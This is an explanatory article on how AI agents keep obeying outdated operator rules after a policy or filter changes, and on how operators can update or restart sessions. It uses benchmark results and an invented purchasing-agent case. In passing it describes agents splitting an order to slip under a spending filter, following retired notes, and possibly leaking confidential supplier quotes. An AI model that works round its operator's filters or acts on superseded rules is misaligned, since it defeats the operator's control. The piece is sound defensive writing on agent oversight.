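The agent may keep following an old rule after the operator changes the filter, because the rule is still in its instructions, conversation or notes.

According to Anthropic's *Session event stream*, the operator of a Managed Agents session can add guidance with a system message when using some models. The original system prompt stays in place, so a purchasing agent might have one instruction that sets a spending limit of $500 and a later one that sets it at $300. The filter can enforce the lower limit either way, but an agent that follows the higher one will keep proposing orders that the filter blocks, or may split a $400 order in two.

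Managed Agents keeps an agent's long-term memory in separate stores, and deleting a session does not delete or change them. If the operator attaches the same store to a new session, that session gets the old notes.

Plans can persist for the same reason. *Anthropic* (Willison, 2025), a blog post about Claude Research, quotes the company's explanation that the lead agent saves its plan to memory because the system cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens. Saving the plan keeps a long task on course but also preserves any step that a later policy forbids.

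Summaries are harder to check than saved plans. When a conversation grows too long, the agent's software has a model replace it with a summary. Chang and colleagues counted 3,170 such replacements in their coding sessions, and 99% of them shortened the context by more than 70%. The researchers did not measure what information was lost. A summary could record that a manager approved routine orders but leave out the limit that applied at the time.

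### How much old rules matter

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build a customer-support agent from a simulated company's documents, then update it five times as the company's policies changed. In one test, the company was an airline with more than 10,000 documents.

When the airline's support agent had all the rules it needed for a request, it handled about seven requests in ten correctly. When it also held six or more outdated versions of rules, it handled about one in three correctly. On one request about a hotel refund, agents that held three or four outdated versions still succeeded in all 14 attempts. The outdated versions may not account for the whole drop, because requests that involve often-changed rules may also be harder for other reasons.

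Agents handled changed rules better when the builder had rewritten the documents as notes, because an update then overwrote the old rule. These agents' success rate was 3 to 7 percentage points lower on changed rules than on new ones. The gap was 11 to 13 points for agents that searched the original documents, which still included the outdated pages.

Deleting a rule without replacing it can also cause errors. In another test, Devanathan and colleagues removed the clause that named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. The right response was to leave the team blank or pass the request to a person. The agents from six of the seven builders failed every such request by sending it to a team named only in a retired note that said it no longer applied. An operator who withdraws a rule should therefore tell the agent what to do instead.

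The coding agents made their updates between rounds of testing, not during a conversation, so these results apply more directly to an agent's memory than to its current context.

Agents may also fail to notice that a rule has changed. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a series of cases, each with four possible actions. A hidden rule determined the best action, and the models could run experiments to work it out. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, the six models that had learned something immediately lost an average of 26.9 points. By the end they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. In 36.3% of the episodes that allowed a comparison, the agent described the rule the same way before and after the change.

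The models were better at noticing that a different factor mattered than that a familiar factor's effect had reversed. These were rules of a simulated environment, not an operator's policy, so the figures don't measure how often an agent would miss a new policy. They are still a good reason to announce a change rather than leave the agent to infer it from blocked actions.

Announcing the change may not be enough in a long session. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models tend to imitate their own earlier responses, and more strongly when the context is longer. An agent that has placed $450 orders for a month has dozens of them in its history, so it may keep placing them after being told of a new $300 limit.

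### Moving cached state to a new version

A language model stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reread its whole history for every word it writes. Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* that text an application had deleted from a conversation could still influence the model if the application kept the old cache, and that rebuilding the cache from the current text removed the effect. An operator who removes an outdated rule from an agent's context should therefore make sure the cache is rebuilt.

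The cache also goes out of date when the operator updates the model. One common way to do this is with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour. The old cache no longer matches the adjusted model, and rebuilding it for many long sessions is slow. *LiveLoRA*, by Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), avoids most of that work by letting the adapter change only the last block of the model. The input to that block for token $t$, written $u_t$, is then the same in every version. Leaving out a constant term, the cached key for that token is

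$$k_t^{(v)} = R_t\bigl(W u_t + s\,B^{(v)} A\,u_t\bigr),$$

where $W$ contains the model's original weights, $A$ and $B^{(v)}$ are the two parts of the adapter, $s$ is a fixed scale and $R_t$ encodes the token's position. Only $B^{(v)}$ changes from one version to the next. The system stores $Wu_t$ and $Au_t$, so it can calculate the new key without rereading the text. The cached values work in the same way, without $R_t$.

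Huang and colleagues proved that, with exact arithmetic, the model then continues exactly as if the new version had reread the whole conversation. For a history of about 32,700 tokens on a small model, the move took 18 milliseconds, while rereading took 919.

This keeps the session consistent with the new weights, but it doesn't guarantee safety. The conversation is unchanged, so the new version can still follow an old rule in it. The tests also used random changes to the adapter, so they don't show whether an adapter confined to the last block could learn a useful behaviour, such as refusing a new kind of fraud.

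Output already on its way to the user when an update happens is a separate problem. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, to study what happens when someone changes an agent's instructions while the model is responding. In 18 trials, users received a total of 170 tokens from the abandoned responses after the change.

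RETIRE labels all output with a version number, much as a policy epoch labels a permission, and checks the number again at delivery. It immediately stops the old version from publishing. The new version inherits only the part of the cache that matches its own context and that the old version can no longer alter. In a replay of 24 interruptions recorded from a coding agent, the ordinary server delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens and RETIRE delivered none.

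An operator could use the same kind of check to hold back text that an old filter approved but the user has not yet received. But RETIRE leaves it to the agent's own software to choose the new context and to deal with anything the agent has done in the outside world. If that software copies an old rule into the new context, RETIRE processes it like any other text. RETIRE also cannot cancel an order that the old version placed.

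### Upgrading a month-old purchasing agent

An invented example shows how an operator might combine these pieces. A company starts a purchasing agent on November 1. The agent may place orders of up to $500 without approval and spend up to $20,000 in any 30 days. On December 1 the company lowers these limits to $300 and $15,000. A filter in the company's payment system enforces the limits.

The operator first blocks new payments so that none go out during the upgrade, then interrupts the session and waits for it to go idle. The agent has one open workflow run, a weekly price comparison, and the operator asks it to stop.

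Several actions are still unfinished.

| Unfinished action | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| A $620 order is waiting for a manager's approval | Denies it, with a note that the agent may submit it again under the new policy |
| A $400 order, within the old limit, is due to go out tonight | Withdraws it, because it now needs approval |
| A $280 payment went out but no confirmation came back | Asks the bank, and learns that the payment succeeded |
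| Suppliers have accepted orders worth $1,100 but have not sent invoices | Lets the orders stand |
| A $90 software subscription renews every month | Decides whether to cancel it, since pausing the agent does not stop the charges |

The spending counter needs translating. The old filter counted a payment when the bank confirmed it, and its total is $13,200. The new filter counts an order when the agent places it, so the operator has to add the uninvoiced orders and the unconfirmed payment:

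$$13{,}200 + 1{,}100 + 280 = 14{,}580.$$

This leaves $420 under the new cap. Copying the old total would have left $1,800, and starting from zero would have left $15,000. The operator also has to transfer the date of each purchase so that the filter can stop counting the purchase when it falls outside the 30-day window. The $620 order cannot go ahead, even with a manager's approval, until enough earlier spending has dropped out of that window.

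The operator then cancels any saved approvals and sends the session its new tool permissions and list of permitted websites. Both have to be complete because they replace the old settings.

Checking the agent's memory takes longer. A search for "$500" finds a note that smaller orders need no approval, and the operator rewrites it. But the search misses a mid-November summary saying that the manager is happy for routine orders to go straight through, and a plan to buy printer supplies in batches of $450. Somebody has to read the notes to find these, perhaps with the help of a second model.

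In this case the operator can reasonably resume the session. The new policy allows nothing that the old one forbade, and the counter has carried over, so the session will also stay within the old limits. The operator adds a message with the new limits and a note that they replace the old ones. With payments still blocked, the operator asks the agent to prepare two trial orders, one for $250 and one for $350. If the agent requests approval only for the second, the operator turns payments back on.

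The answer would be different if the new policy also let the agent email suppliers. In November the agent read confidential quotes from competing firms, so it could now reveal one supplier's prices to another, a leak like the one from A to C. A filter on outgoing email might miss a hint such as "we have seen lower offers, around $40 a unit". It would be safer to retire the session and start a new one that has never had access to the quotes.

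The operator should prepare the handover from the company's own records and list open orders, past spending with dates, and approved suppliers. A summary written by the old agent could include the quotes. The new session should also run without the old memory store until someone has cleaned it. The operator can archive the old session to keep its history for auditors, since deleting it would destroy both that history and the files the session produced.

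### Restarting on a schedule

Restarting every agent at regular intervals would limit how long an old filter could stay in use. Some platforms already force such restarts. Vercel, which rents out isolated environments where agents can run code, stops each run after at most 24 hours, although files can carry over to the next run.

A restart also removes the old conversation, including earlier responses that the agent might imitate. But without that context, the agent may ask questions that people have already answered or order the same goods twice.

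A rough calculation can help in choosing the interval. Suppose updates reach a session only when it restarts, every $R$ hours. An update then waits $R/2$ hours on average. If each restart costs $c$ in lost work, important updates arrive at a rate of $u$ per hour, and each hour on an outdated filter costs $h$, the total cost per hour is

$$\frac{c}{R} + \frac{u h R}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest when} \qquad R = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{u h}} .$$

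If a restart costs $20, an important update arrives every 15 days and each hour on the old filter costs $1, the best interval between restarts is five days. If each hour costs $25, the best interval is one day. The hourly cost is mostly guesswork, but the interval depends only on its square root, so an estimate that is four times too high only halves the interval.

An operator who knows about a serious weakness should not wait for the next scheduled restart. Scheduled restarts are more useful as a backstop for sessions the operator has lost track of and problems nobody has noticed.

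Restarting an agent resets any per-session limit, such as the export cap, unless the operator keeps the counter outside the session. It leaves the agent's memory and files in place. An agent that writes itself detailed notes before each restart will lose less context but carry over more of the old rules.

One compromise is to divide the handover by type of information. The agent takes its rules from the current policy, facts about orders and spending from the company's records, and only the state of work in progress from its own notes. The software could apply the same division whenever it summarises a long conversation, which would refresh the rules without a full restart.
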